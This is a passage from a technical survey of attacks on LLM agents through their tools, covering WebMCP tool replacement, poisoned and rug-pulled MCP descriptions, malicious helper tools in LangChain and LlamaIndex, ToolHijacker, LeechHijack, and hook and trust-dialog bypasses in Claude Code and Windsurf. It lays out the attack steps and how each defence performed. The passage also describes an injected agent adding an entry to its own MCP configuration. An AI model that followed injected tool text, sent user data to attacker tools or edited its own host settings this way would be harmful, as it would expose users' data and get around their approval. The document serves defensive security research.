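WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent. An online shop, for example, can provide a checkout tool so the agent does not have to find and click the right buttons. The page's scripts register these tools and can add or remove them at any time while the page is open. Many pages also load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and these scripts can register tools too.

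*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a malicious script of this kind could do. The agents had four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, completing a purchase and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and sent it data from the task. The last column of the table shows how often the agent also completed the user's task, averaged over the three models.

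| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool and register a malicious one under its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Register the malicious tool under that name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Describe the malicious tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Put the same kind of instruction in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
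| Combine a change to the tools with a misleading description | 78% | 35% | 70% | 85% |

A better model offers little protection against a replaced tool, because the model requests the right name and the page connects that name to the wrong code. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models, also failed every time in both replacement attacks. Replacing a tool usually interrupted the user's task, which might alert the user, while the misleading descriptions usually did not interrupt it. Lee and colleagues attribute the interruptions to their own malicious tools and say an attacker could return a valid response to keep the task going.

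The attacks' success depended on timing. In a separate test, replacing a tool before the agent started succeeded every time, but replacing it at any of three later points always failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement must come before the tool's first use. However, two of the later points also came before the first use, so the replacement may have to come even earlier. The success rate of an attack through the tool's description fell gradually, from 82% before any sensitive data had entered the context to 28% just before the agent's final action.

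The experiments used a software substitute for Chrome's built-in WebMCP, and the agent ran outside the browser, so the results may differ in a real browser with its full security rules.

### Showing users the full description

Invariant recommended that hosts show users the full description and distinguish the text meant for the model. A user who read the addition tool's description would probably have noticed the request for a private key. When Willison wrote about the problem in April 2025, some hosts showed descriptions at first but did not alert users to later changes. The specification he quoted recommended, but did not require, that applications make clear which tools the model can see.

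Some malicious descriptions look reasonable even in full. In the invoice scenario, a reviewer might accept that a fraud check needs recent invoices. The approval window may also omit part of a description. Rashidi tested eight ways of placing an attacker's text in tool information, and in all eight the text reached the point where the host passes it to the model. One used characters that the approval window does not display, so even a careful reader would have missed it. Rashidi's measurements cover what the host receives and shows, but not whether a model would follow the hidden text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the attack that relied on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 valid runs.

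Software can check descriptions more consistently than users do, but it also misses attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looked for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a particular kind of file. Some of the missed attacks arrived in a tool's output, which a description scanner does not check.

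Li, Wang and colleagues tested detectors that use a language model to judge each description. With o1-mini as the judge, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard flagged about 17% of MCPTox's poisoned tools and 1% of the optimised ones. Another method flagged 77% and 31%, respectively.

### Pinning the approved version

Pinning addresses the rug pull. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its description, which is a short value computed from the text. Each time the host loads the tool, it computes the hash again and asks for new approval if the hash has changed. In the invoice scenario, this would have stopped the attack at the second phase if someone had read the new text and objected to it.

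On 11 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* announced a free scanner that checked for changed tool descriptions. MCP-Scan connected to the user's servers only when the user ran it, so a change made between scans could take effect before the scanner detected it. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined in 2026 compared a tool's description with an earlier version. According to Rashidi, MCP itself does not enforce renewed approval when a description changes.

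Adoption has been slow partly because organisations disagree over who should provide the protection. Shaikh and Montaruli submitted five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's official software development kit replied that hosts should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain's maintainers said their library was not the place for validation. Microsoft's security response team rejected a report about AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, because the documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. However, the invoice scenario from Microsoft's own security researchers starts with a trusted server that turns malicious. For that scenario, Microsoft recommends that companies review a change to a tool's description as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions.

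Pinning does not protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, and it does not cover tool output or sampling requests. Fixing the version of a local server's package keeps its code from changing, but the operator of a remote server can change the code behind an unchanged description. Frequent legitimate updates would also add to approval fatigue.

### Limiting what passes between servers

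Invariant also proposed stricter boundaries between servers, with controls on which data may pass from one to another. Such controls could help even when the model follows a malicious instruction. In the experiment with the addition tool, a rule against sending private files to outside servers would have prevented the theft.

The same rule would not have stopped the email redirection. In that experiment, the user's message went to the trusted email server, which was allowed to receive it, and only the recipient was wrong. No data passed through the malicious server. Preventing this attack requires checking the argument, for example by showing the user the actual recipient before the email is sent.

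The invoice scenario is harder to cover with a general rule because the outside server legitimately needs a supplier's bank details. A control must allow those details but block the summary of thirty invoices in the same call. Microsoft recommends its Purview software, which can inspect tool-call arguments and block sensitive data, along with human approval for high-impact actions. It presents no test of how well these measures stop the attack. MCP-Scan more narrowly looked for descriptions that refer to another server's tools. This could expose shadowing before a task begins, but it doesn't limit the data an agent sends.

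Lee and colleagues did test a restriction on data, along with a rule against replacing tools. Their system limited the arguments that third-party tools could receive, and it rejected a tool if a script from a different source had already registered its name. The success rate fell to zero for all five attacks in the table, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In most attempts the agent still called the tool that the attacker wanted, but no data reached the attacker. Lee and colleagues enforced both rules in the program that connected the agent to the page, and they have not measured the rules' drawbacks on a real website.

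## Helper tools that insert themselves into a task in LangChain and LlamaIndex

The description of Invariant Labs' addition tool for Cursor was suspicious because it included a request for a private key, which isn't needed to add two numbers. A malicious tool can also enter a task without such a request. In *Les Dissonances*, Li and colleagues wrote tools described only as helpers for other tools, for example to prepare their input or check their output. Agents called these helpers just before or just after the tools they were supposed to support.

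The researchers call the attack cross-tool harvesting and polluting. A helper can collect data from the task (harvesting) or change data that another tool will use or has produced (polluting). The researchers tested the attack on tools for LangChain and for LlamaIndex, another library for building agents. Outside developers contribute many of these tools, and an agent typically has several at once.

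### A ticker lookup before a news search

YahooFinanceNews, a real tool available for both libraries, finds news about a public company. It takes the company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, rather than its name. Li and colleagues wrote a malicious tool, CompanyToTicker, with a description that simply offers to find a company's ticker. A task then runs as follows:

1. The user asks for financial news about a company and gives its name.
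2. The model has two relevant descriptions in its context. The news tool needs a ticker, and CompanyToTicker provides one.
3. The model calls CompanyToTicker, which delivers the query to the attacker's code.
4. The attacker's code returns a ticker, which may be the right one or a different one.
5. The model calls YahooFinanceNews with that ticker and summarises the news for the user.

GPT-4o-mini could already supply the tickers of public companies, and it used the news tool correctly when the CompanyToTicker helper was absent. The agent still called the helper when it was available. Li and colleagues explain that agents tend to rely on tools over what the model learned in training, which may be out of date.

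In one test run, a helper changed Netflix's ticker to Nike's. Li and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to trade shares could place a wrong order based on such a result.

### A validator after a price lookup

A helper can also run after the victim tool, which is the tool it attaches itself to. For example, PolygonFinancials fetches stock prices and other financial data, and the researchers presented their FinancialsDataValidator as a tool that checks this data for consistency and correct formatting.

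1. The user asks for a share price.
2. The model calls PolygonFinancials, which returns the correct price.
3. The model passes the result to FinancialsDataValidator.
4. The validator raises the price by 10% and returns it as checked data.
5. The model gives the user the higher price.

The correct price is still in the model's context, so the model could in principle detect the difference. But the validator's stated purpose could lead the model to use the second figure.

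### Ways of attaching to a victim tool

Li and colleagues call this kind of attachment "hooking", which is unrelated to the hooks that a host application runs. They describe several ways to do it.

The ticker example relies on **knowledge that the victim tool needs**. Other tools require an airport code or an entry's identifier in the Wikidata database, and a helper can offer to look these up.

An attacker can also present a helper as a way to format another tool's input. LangChain's YouTube search tool expects a name and a number separated by a comma, and the researchers wrote a tool described as building this input. When a query mentioned a particular election candidate, the tool replaced it with a search for a scandal about that candidate. The replacement code ran on the attacker's server, so it was not in the tool a developer would install. Other helpers were presented as validators for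 web addresses or JSON, a common format for structured data. Agents called the JSON helper before running shell commands, whether or not it could validate anything.

Some helpers are designed to be called in a certain situation instead of with a particular tool. One is described as explaining errors, so the agent calls it when any other tool fails. Another is described as checking the user's prompt for attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. Agents called it at the start of a task and passed it the prompt. A third is described as checking database commands for security flaws before the agent runs them. The last two are presented as security tools, which a cautious developer might be especially willing to install.

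The last method uses **wording that makes a model more likely to choose a tool**, which matters when a legitimate tool offers the same service. In one test, the researchers gave an agent Google Search and a malicious search tool described as fast. The agent's model, Qwen2.5, chose the malicious tool for all 30 queries.

They then automated the search for such wording. Their program gives a model pairs of similar tools, records which it picks, and has a second model rewrite the most successful descriptions to stress a quality such as efficiency. GPT-4o-mini always chose the rewritten tool over Google Search but never over You Search, whose own description already contained wording that makes models more likely to choose a tool. In many comparisons, Llama 3.1 chose the rewritten tool about half the time, mainly because it tended to pick whichever tool came first.

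Rewriting also improved helper tools that were not direct competitors. One helper's rate of attaching itself to a Wikipedia tool rose from 57% to 74%. The rate for YahooFinanceNews stayed at about 50% because many test queries already contained a ticker, so the helper was not needed. When the queries used company names, the helper succeeded almost every time.

### Descriptions that arrive at run time

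A developer who reviews a tool before installing it may not see the description that the model will receive. In LangChain, a toolkit author can write one general tool and have the program create specific tools from it when the agent starts. The program assigns each tool's name and description at that point and can fetch them from the author's server. Existing tools for services such as Zapier use this technique, which lets an author add functions without releasing a new package.

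Li and colleagues loaded a description from a server for a tool that claims to put place names into the format that Yelp's business search expects. The installed package contained only that harmless description, and with it the agent did not call the helper. The server then supplied a version with an explicit order to use the helper before every Yelp search, and the agent complied and passed the user's location to the helper. An attacker may therefore need a direct instruction, because a plausible offer of help is not always enough. Loading the description from a server keeps that instruction out of the code that a reviewer reads.

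This method can deliver the malicious text the first time the agent runs, whereas a rug pull changes a description after approval. Pinning would have to cover the description the host sends to the model, because the package never changes.

Even a reviewer who has a tool's full description may find it hard to judge whether the tool is malicious. Li and colleagues found legitimate LangChain tools whose descriptions contain instructions, in capital letters, for the model to always use them.

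### How a helper harvests and pollutes data

LangChain and LlamaIndex are designed so that a tool cannot directly access the results of other tools. But the model can read all of those results, and a helper tool can get the model to copy them into the helper's arguments. The request for the data can be in the tool's main description or in the description of a single argument, and sometimes the argument's name is enough to make the model supply the data.

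In one research example, a user wants to find the airport nearest Cali, Colombia. A malicious location checker is presented as a way to confirm that the place matches the user's current address, which seems useful because people sometimes book flights from the wrong city with the same name. If the address is already in the context, the model passes it to the checker, which can then send it to the attacker's server, much as a legitimate tool would contact its own service.

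The data a helper can harvest depends partly on when it runs. A helper that runs before the victim tool can obtain the user's query and anything earlier in the task, and one that runs afterwards can also obtain the victim tool's output. The researchers identified medical search queries, home addresses and the contents of documents among the data open to harvesting.

Pollution also works whether the helper runs before or after the victim tool. A helper that runs first gives the victim tool the wrong input, as in the Netflix example, so the tool returns a correct answer to the wrong question. A helper that runs afterwards changes the tool's answer, as the price validator did.

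### Two formal properties

Li and colleagues define a successful malicious tool by two properties. Let T be the legitimate tools, t_mal the malicious one and Sᵢ the agent's context at step *i*. The first property, context-aligned execution, requires that for every context

exec(T, Sᵢ) ≈ exec(T ∪ {t_mal}, Sᵢ).

The agent's sequence of tool calls and outputs should mean nearly the same with the malicious tool as without it. The paper gives no numerical limit for "nearly the same", but the output has to be the kind of thing the task would normally produce, such as a price where the user expects a price. The answer itself can differ, as when a validator adds 10% to the price.

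For the second property, tool-selection hijacking, let T* be the set of legitimate tools that the agent is most likely to select in context Sᵢ. The property requires that

Pr(T* ∪ {t_mal} | Sᵢ) ≥ Pr(T* | Sᵢ) + ε, where ε > 0.

The agent must be more likely to select its usual tools together with the malicious one than to select the usual tools alone.

The attack is hard to detect because the tool's execution fits the context of the task, while many defences look for output that does not belong there. However, the experiment uses a looser measure of success than the one used for tool-selection hijacking.

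### Testing 66 real tools

The researchers built a program called Chord to find out how many real tools a helper could attach itself to. They collected 281 tools between October 2024 and March 2025 and tested the 66 that didn't require paid accounts or a complicated setup. For each tool, Chord used GPT-4o to write example queries and two malicious helpers, one to run before the victim tool and one after.

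Chord tested each helper in five rounds, using a different query and a fresh agent each time. If fewer than three rounds succeeded, Chord could rewrite the helper and try again. It then tested harvesting and polluting on the tools it had hijacked. The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in at least one of the five rounds in either position. They confirmed the results by hand.

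| Attack | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All (66 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 27 | 23 | 50 (75%) |
| Harvesting | 27 | 21 | 48 (72%) |
| Polluting | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The paper's introduction describes the 72% and 68% as shares of the hijacked tools, but in its results table they are shares of all 66 tools. As shares of the 50 hijacked tools, they would be 96% and 90%.

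A single success in five rounds is a low threshold and would not establish tool-selection hijacking, since the agent left the helper out in the other four rounds. But among the hijacked tools, the median success rate was 100% for helpers that ran before the victim tool. For helpers that ran afterwards, it was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. Polluting was less reliable. Only half of the tools vulnerable to it were polluted in two or more of the five rounds.

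Li and colleagues regard their counts as a lower bound, because a better helper might succeed where Chord's did not. But the 66 tools were not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the libraries as a whole. A tool can also count as vulnerable without containing a bug. YahooFinanceNews works as its developers intended, and they could do little about a malicious helper beyond accepting company names directly.

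The model made a large difference. The researchers reused the LangChain helpers with two other models:

| Model | Hijacking, helper runs before | Hijacking, helper runs after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Llama-4-Scout often resisted by accident, because it called the helper and the victim tool at the same time or made calls with invalid names or arguments. Li and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are usually easier to hijack, because they understand how the helper relates to the victim tool. Three models are weak evidence for this, and Chord had developed the helpers with GPT-4o, which may have favoured attacks on that model.

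The newest models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested in 2026 resisted most poisoned MCP descriptions. These models may not resist the helpers described here as well, because a tool description that only offers to look up a ticker contains no suspicious command to refuse.

### Four add-on defences

Li and colleagues next tested four existing defences on ten of the hijacked tools:

- A **tool filter** asks a model to remove tools that the user's request does not need before the agent starts.
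- **Spotlighting** puts markers around tool output and tells the model not to follow instructions between them.
- An **injection detector** is a small trained model that checks tool output for prompt injections.
- **AirGapAgent** removes data from a tool call's arguments if the task does not require it. The researchers built their own version of this idea.

The table gives the average success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

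| Defence | Hijacking, before | Harvesting, before | Polluting, before | Hijacking, after | Harvesting, after | Polluting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 49% | 18% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| Tool filter | 67% | 51% | 13% | 57% | 61% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 60% | 59% | 19% | 79% | 40% | 35% |
| Injection detector | 77% | 50% | 20% | 76% | 61% | 29% |
| AirGapAgent | 66% | 55% | 11% | 74% | 44% | 47% |

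With ten tools and five rounds, each hijacking rate is based on at most 50 attempts, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance. Some attacks succeeded more often with a defence in place. The test is large enough to show that none of the four defences came close to stopping the attack, but too small to rank them.

Spotlighting and the injection detector miss attacks because they look for instructions in tool output, and these helpers return only data, such as a ticker or a price. AirGapAgent misses attacks because it removes data that seems irrelevant, and the helpers ask for data that fits the task.

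The tool filter acts earlier, when the agent's tools are chosen, and Li and colleagues consider it the most effective of the four. But it sometimes removed legitimate tools along with the helpers. For a question about stock prices, it removed both the helper and the DuckDuckGo search tool that the agent needed. The researchers could also defeat the filter by changing a helper's description. They also got helpers past IsolateGPT and ACE, two systems that restrict plugins more thoroughly.

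Users may not notice anything wrong. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested a related attack, in which one tool's poisoned description adds malicious steps to a task. In those tests, the agent still completed most of what users had asked for.

### Getting the helper installed

All of Li and colleagues' results assume that the agent already has the malicious tool. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious code in agent tools, lists three conditions for a complete attack: a user must install the tool, the agent must select it, and its code must do something harmful. Chord tests what happens after installation, so its 75% is the share of tools that a helper could attach itself to once a developer had installed the helper. The chance that an attack succeeds in practice also depends on how often developers install such helpers.

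Li and colleagues argue that developers could realistically install such tools, partly because they import tools in bundles. The libraries' guidelines for reviewing contributions also do not focus on security, and Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models and tools, let developers publish tools without vetting. Auditors had found dozens of exploitable flaws in tools that outside developers contributed to the libraries.

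This evidence shows that an attacker could publish a malicious tool and that reviewers might miss it, but not that developers would choose it. The researchers placed their helpers directly in test agents and did not measure whether anyone would install a tool for looking up tickers. A targeted helper also works only if its victim tool is present, although a general one, such as the JSON validator, can attach itself to many tools.

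An attacker who gets a tool installed could also have its code try to read stored passwords directly, but such code is more likely to alarm a reviewer, and a sandbox could block it. A helper tool's code can look like an ordinary connection to an online service, while the model passes it data from the rest of the task.

### ToolHijacker: replacing a rival

A helper works only if the victim tool also runs, because it takes data from that tool or passes data to it. By contrast, *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the ToolHijacker attack, in which a malicious tool replaces an honest one. For example, when the user asks about the weather, the agent calls the attacker's weather tool instead of the real one.

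Shi and colleagues studied agents with too many tools to fit in the model's context. Such an agent first uses a retriever, a program that finds the *k* tool descriptions closest in meaning to the user's request. The model then selects a tool from that short list. A malicious tool has to get through both stages, so the researchers build its description from two parts. One part resembles the requests that users are likely to make, which gets the tool onto the short list. The other leads the model to select it.

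The attacker cannot see or query the victim's model, retriever or tools. Shi and colleagues therefore optimise the description *d* on an imitation of the victim's system. With sample requests q₁, …, q_m and a collection of sample tools D, they look for the description that maximises

(1/m) Σᵢ 1[E(qᵢ, Top-k(qᵢ; D ∪ {d})) = o],

where Top-k gives the short list, E is the imitation model's choice from it and *o* is the choice of the malicious tool. The result is the share of requests for which the malicious tool wins. *ToolTweak* (2025), a study of a similar attack, compares the method to jailbreaks, because both look for text that makes a model produce particular words, in this case a tool's name.

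One version of the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 96.4% of tests with a library of 199 tools and 85.1% with a library of 9,650. Success rates ranged from 70% to 100% across eight models and two versions of the attack. Both parts of the tool's description mattered. In one test, a tool with only the first part always reached the short list, but the model chose it 5% of the time. With only the second part, the tool reached the list in 65% of cases and the model chose it in 63%.

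The same version of the attack also succeeded at least 90% of the time against models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, two defences that teach a model to ignore injected instructions. Shi and colleagues say this is because the malicious descriptions contain no obvious instructions and stay on the subject of the user's task. The best detector of unnatural text they tried missed most of these descriptions, though its exact detection rate is uncertain because there were only seven per library.

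The success rates measure only which tool the model chose. The test prompt required the model to pick exactly one tool from the list and output only its name. The model could not call several tools or compare their results, and no malicious tool ran. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like Li and colleagues, Shi and colleagues assume that the malicious tool is already in the agent's library.

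### LeechHijack: extra work for the attacker

A malicious tool can also leave the user's data alone and use the agent's computing power. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built MCP tools that make an agent answer an attacker's questions at the user's expense:

1. The agent calls the tool for the user's task.
2. The tool does its job but keeps the result. It gets a question from the attacker's server and returns that to the agent.
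3. The model treats the question as part of the task, works out an answer and calls the tool again.
4. The tool sends the answer to the attacker and gives the agent the result it had kept.
5. The agent goes on with the user's task.

The injection arrives in the tool's output, so the tool's description can be entirely accurate. The agent does more reasoning and makes an extra tool call, but the tool uses only permissions it already has. Each question typically used more than 6,000 tokens, the units of text providers charge for. The extra work added an average of 18.62% to the cost of a normal request.

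Zhang and colleagues took the extra questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The average success rate of 77.25% that they present as a result for four families of models is the average for one model, DeepSeek, in three agent set-ups. When they compared the four models in a single set-up, the rates were 75.6% for GPT-4o, 67.9% for DeepSeek, 65.0% for Qwen and 43.6% for Gemini. Some of the failures may simply be wrong answers, since these models' published scores on MMLU are between 81% and 89%.

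Zhang and colleagues also say that the attack has little effect on the user's own task. This was true in many of their tests, but agents built with Pydantic AI did worse in six of seven task categories, by 7 to 25 percentage points. Users of those agents might notice the decline even if they never checked the cost.

Existing scanners did not recognise the malicious tools. MCP-Scan's only warning was about the arithmetic symbols in a calculator's description. MCP-watch reported the same number of problems for the malicious and original versions.

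A language model that reviewed the agent's log after the task did better, though results varied by agent. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to look for an attack through tool calls, it caught 96% of attacks on one agent running Qwen but only 39% on OWL, an agent with more complicated logs. On average, it wrongly flagged about 5% of normal runs. When they asked it to look for any departure from the user's task, it caught nearly every attack but also flagged about 81% of normal runs. Both reviews happen after the user has paid for the extra work.

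## Launch settings and hooks that run code beneath the model

Poisoned descriptions and helper tools work only if the model requests the call the attacker wants. But a host application also runs programs that the model never requested. It starts local MCP servers when a session opens and runs hooks at fixed points in the agent loop. A settings file specifies which program to run in both cases. An attacker who can change that file can run code with the host's permissions, however well the model resists prompt injection.

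### How a host starts a local server

A local MCP server is an ordinary program, and the host has to start it before requesting its list of tools. Tamasevicius (2026), in *Browser MCP*, a guide to one such server, describes the usual arrangement, in which a code editor launches the server as a child process using a command from a configuration file. A child process is a program that another program starts, and it normally has the same permissions. The launch goes as follows:

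1. The host reads an entry in its configuration, which gives the server's name, a command and the command's arguments.
2. The host asks the operating system to run that command.
3. The host tries to exchange MCP messages with the new process through its standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio.
4. If the process replies correctly, the host fetches its tool descriptions and passes them to the model.

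A malicious command does its damage in step 2, before the model receives anything from the server in step 4. The command doesn't have to start an MCP server, because the operating system will run any program specified in the entry.

GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, let users add their own MCP servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, researchers at the security company OX Security found that the agent's server would run any command they entered. When the command failed to start an MCP server, GPT Researcher returned an error, but the command had already run. The host can't easily avoid running the command first, because it finds out whether a program is an MCP server by running it and waiting for a reply.

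The researchers first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, which GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP software kits, which developers use to add the protocol to their products. LangChain's adapter passes the command and arguments to the official kit without checking them. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, reports the same behaviour in the kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust.

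### Design flaw or expected behaviour

OX Security calls this a critical design flaw in MCP. It reported the flaw to Anthropic and recommended changes to the kits, but Anthropic declined to change the protocol's design and, like LangChain, called the behaviour expected. In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, and it holds developers responsible for securing the code they build on the kits.

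Anthropic's argument applies to a developer who adds a server to a coding assistant on their own computer. The developer could already run the same command in a terminal, so the configuration file doesn't let them do anything new. But the argument doesn't apply to a website where a stranger enters the command and the company's server runs it, because the stranger gains access to the company's machine and its staff never see a request for permission.

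One could blame the website's developers for that, because they connected a public form to a function that starts programs. OX Security replies that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger, especially when the kit includes no warning. Its researchers made over 30 disclosures to affected projects, which led to ten entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Other researchers had separately reported the same mistake in at least five more products. Since so many teams made the same mistake, the function's design probably contributes to the problem.

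OX Security's estimates of scale are weaker evidence. It cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but a download does not show that an outsider can reach the launch settings. OX also sells a product that detects this pattern in code. The company's most direct evidence is that it ran commands on six live services.

OX Security suggested two changes to the kits. Developers could define a list of complete commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, developers would have to set an option with an alarming name before the kit accepted arbitrary commands. The option would not block an attack, but it would alert developers who had not realised that the function could run any program.

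An allowlist of program names alone is not enough. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX Security got past both checks in one step, because one of the allowed programs, which runs software packages, also accepts another command as an argument. Allowing only a fixed list of complete commands would prevent this, but it would also stop users from adding servers the developer had not anticipated. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests a fix might break existing functions.

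### Who can write the configuration

In practice, the danger depends on who can change the launch settings. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes very different arrangements across products:

| Product | Who could set the command | Status reported by OX Security |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach the server | All versions affected |
| GPT Researcher | Anyone who could open its interface, or a web page the user visited | Versions 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
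| Bisheng | Any registered user, with registration open to all | Patched |
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Letta | A logged-in user who altered a network request | Patched on the official site |
| Windsurf | The agent itself, after it processed a malicious page | Reported, no fix listed |

LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, was designed to run on a user's own computer, but OX Security found 915 copies reachable over the internet. LangFlow gave a session token to anyone who requested one, and the token was enough to add a server with an arbitrary command. An attack might not have worked on every exposed copy. OX Security reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

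Running the software locally did not always protect the user either. With GPT Researcher, a malicious web page in the user's browser could make the local program run a command.

The settings page of Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only connections to remote servers, but the program behind the page still accepted local ones. OX Security changed the server type to local in a request on its way to Letta and ran commands on Letta's production servers.

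Windsurf, a coding assistant, is the only product in the table where the attack goes through the model. The user copies a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website, but the site serves different content to Windsurf, including an injection. The agent follows the injection and adds an entry to its own MCP configuration, and Windsurf immediately runs the command in that entry. Because the agent can edit the file that lists the programs its host will start, one successful injection is enough to run a program on the user's machine.

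Other coding assistants, including Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, require at least one approval before the agent can edit the file. OX Security's summary lists both Cursor and Windsurf under attacks that need no click, but its detailed advisory lists only Windsurf. Anthropic's point about permission therefore applies to most assistants, but the protection may be limited because OX Security says users may approve the edit without knowing what it contains.

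Some vendors rejected the reports because their products run the command inside a sandbox. OX Security accepts that this can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but notes that the attacker could still use the vendor's computers, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has acknowledged a related gap. A proposal to the project states that the specification did not cover "one-click" installation of local servers, so a host could run a command embedded in an installation link without showing it to the user. The proposal also warns that people may get used to approving any command labelled as an MCP server.

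### What a hook can do to a tool call

Hooks also run from settings, but they let an attacker influence the agent's control flow more directly than a local server does. The server runs as a separate process and offers new tools. A hook can run after the model requests a tool call but before the host executes it, and it can affect calls to every tool the agent has.

*Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research, describes the ordinary uses of hooks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A hook can format a file after every edit or block changes to production files. Developers use hooks because hooks run every time, whereas a model might fail to follow an instruction to format its code.

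The same reliability helps an attacker, because a hook does not need the model to comply. If a host lets hooks approve calls, a malicious hook can approve one without giving the user a chance to refuse. It can also block a call so that the agent tries something else, or change an argument, as the hook in the date-formatter example did to redirect the emailed contract.

### Project files that ran code in Claude Code

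Claude Code can read settings from a file inside a project, so a team can share them. Anyone who can add files to the project can therefore include a hook that runs on their colleagues' computers. When a developer opens a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust its files. Donenfeld and Vanunu found three ways this prompt failed to protect the developer.

They began with a hook set to open the calculator at the start of a session, as a harmless test. They accepted the trust dialog, and the calculator opened without another prompt. They had expected a prompt for the hook because the dialog said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and the program did ask before running ordinary shell commands. In its advisory, which appears in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that the dialog did not make clear that there would be no further prompt.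 Anthropic fixed the problem by rewriting the warning to tell users what they are agreeing to, but accepting it still allows the project's hooks to run.

The next flaw, CVE-2025-59536, involved local MCP servers. Claude Code normally asks each team member once before using a server from the project's shared configuration (Tamasevicius, 2026, *Claude MCP*). Two settings could approve such servers automatically, and the project's own settings file could include them. A malicious project could therefore contain both a command and the setting that approved it. In the researchers' test, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they could answer. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that project servers wait for the user's approval even when those settings are present.

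CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker steal a user's API key, a credential for Anthropic's paid service, without running a program. A project could change the web address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model, and Claude Code sent some requests before the user had answered the trust dialog. Each of these requests contained the key, so an attacker could collect it by setting the address to their own server. Anthropic's fix delays all requests until the user has accepted the dialog.

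ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 for the hook and server flaws but only 5.3 for the key theft. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that a stolen key could do wider damage, because it may give access to files a whole team has stored with Anthropic. The service did not allow downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers used the key to have Claude make a copy, which they could download.

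The address setting could in principle also affect control flow. The host runs the tool calls it receives from that address, so a malicious server there could send its own calls in place of the model's. Donenfeld and Vanunu did not test this, and the host would still have prompted the user about calls that need approval.

All three attacks could reach developers through a malicious contribution to a legitimate project, a useful-looking project published as bait, or a stolen account inside a company. Reviewers tend to examine settings files less carefully than program code. Many treat them as background information about a project, but these files contained commands.

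### More ways around the trust dialog

Anthropic had fixed the hook and server flaws by late September 2025, but code could still run before the trust dialog. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the software company Sonar, reports that certain hooks also ran at startup, as did a script that a setting names for fetching the API key. Both could run because Claude Code loaded them from the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project.

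The other cause was Git, which developers use to track changes to their files. Claude Code ran a Git command at startup to check the state of the project, and Git's project settings can name a program to run during that check. After a Claude Code update removed the command, Nizry found that Claude Code still ran five other Git commands. One of them could start a program to verify signatures, and the project could choose that program. Version 2.0.71 fixed the problems by delaying these operations until after the user's decision.

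Later flaws affected the record of what the user had trusted and the protection of the settings file. CraftedSignal's *Claude Code Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing* (2026) describes a project containing a file that pointed to a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code treated the new project as part of that folder, skipped the trust dialog and ran the project's hooks.

According to the vulnerability tracker Intruder, the sandbox in which Claude Code ran commands did not protect the main project settings file if that file did not yet exist. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add a hook that would run outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code.

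These bugs had different causes, but each let the project's contents take effect before a decision that was supposed to be the user's. Delaying one operation until after the dialog was not enough while others still ran before it.

### Cursor's approval by name

Cursor asked users to approve a project's MCP server before it ran. However, *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how Cursor recorded only the name of the approved configuration entry, not its command or arguments.

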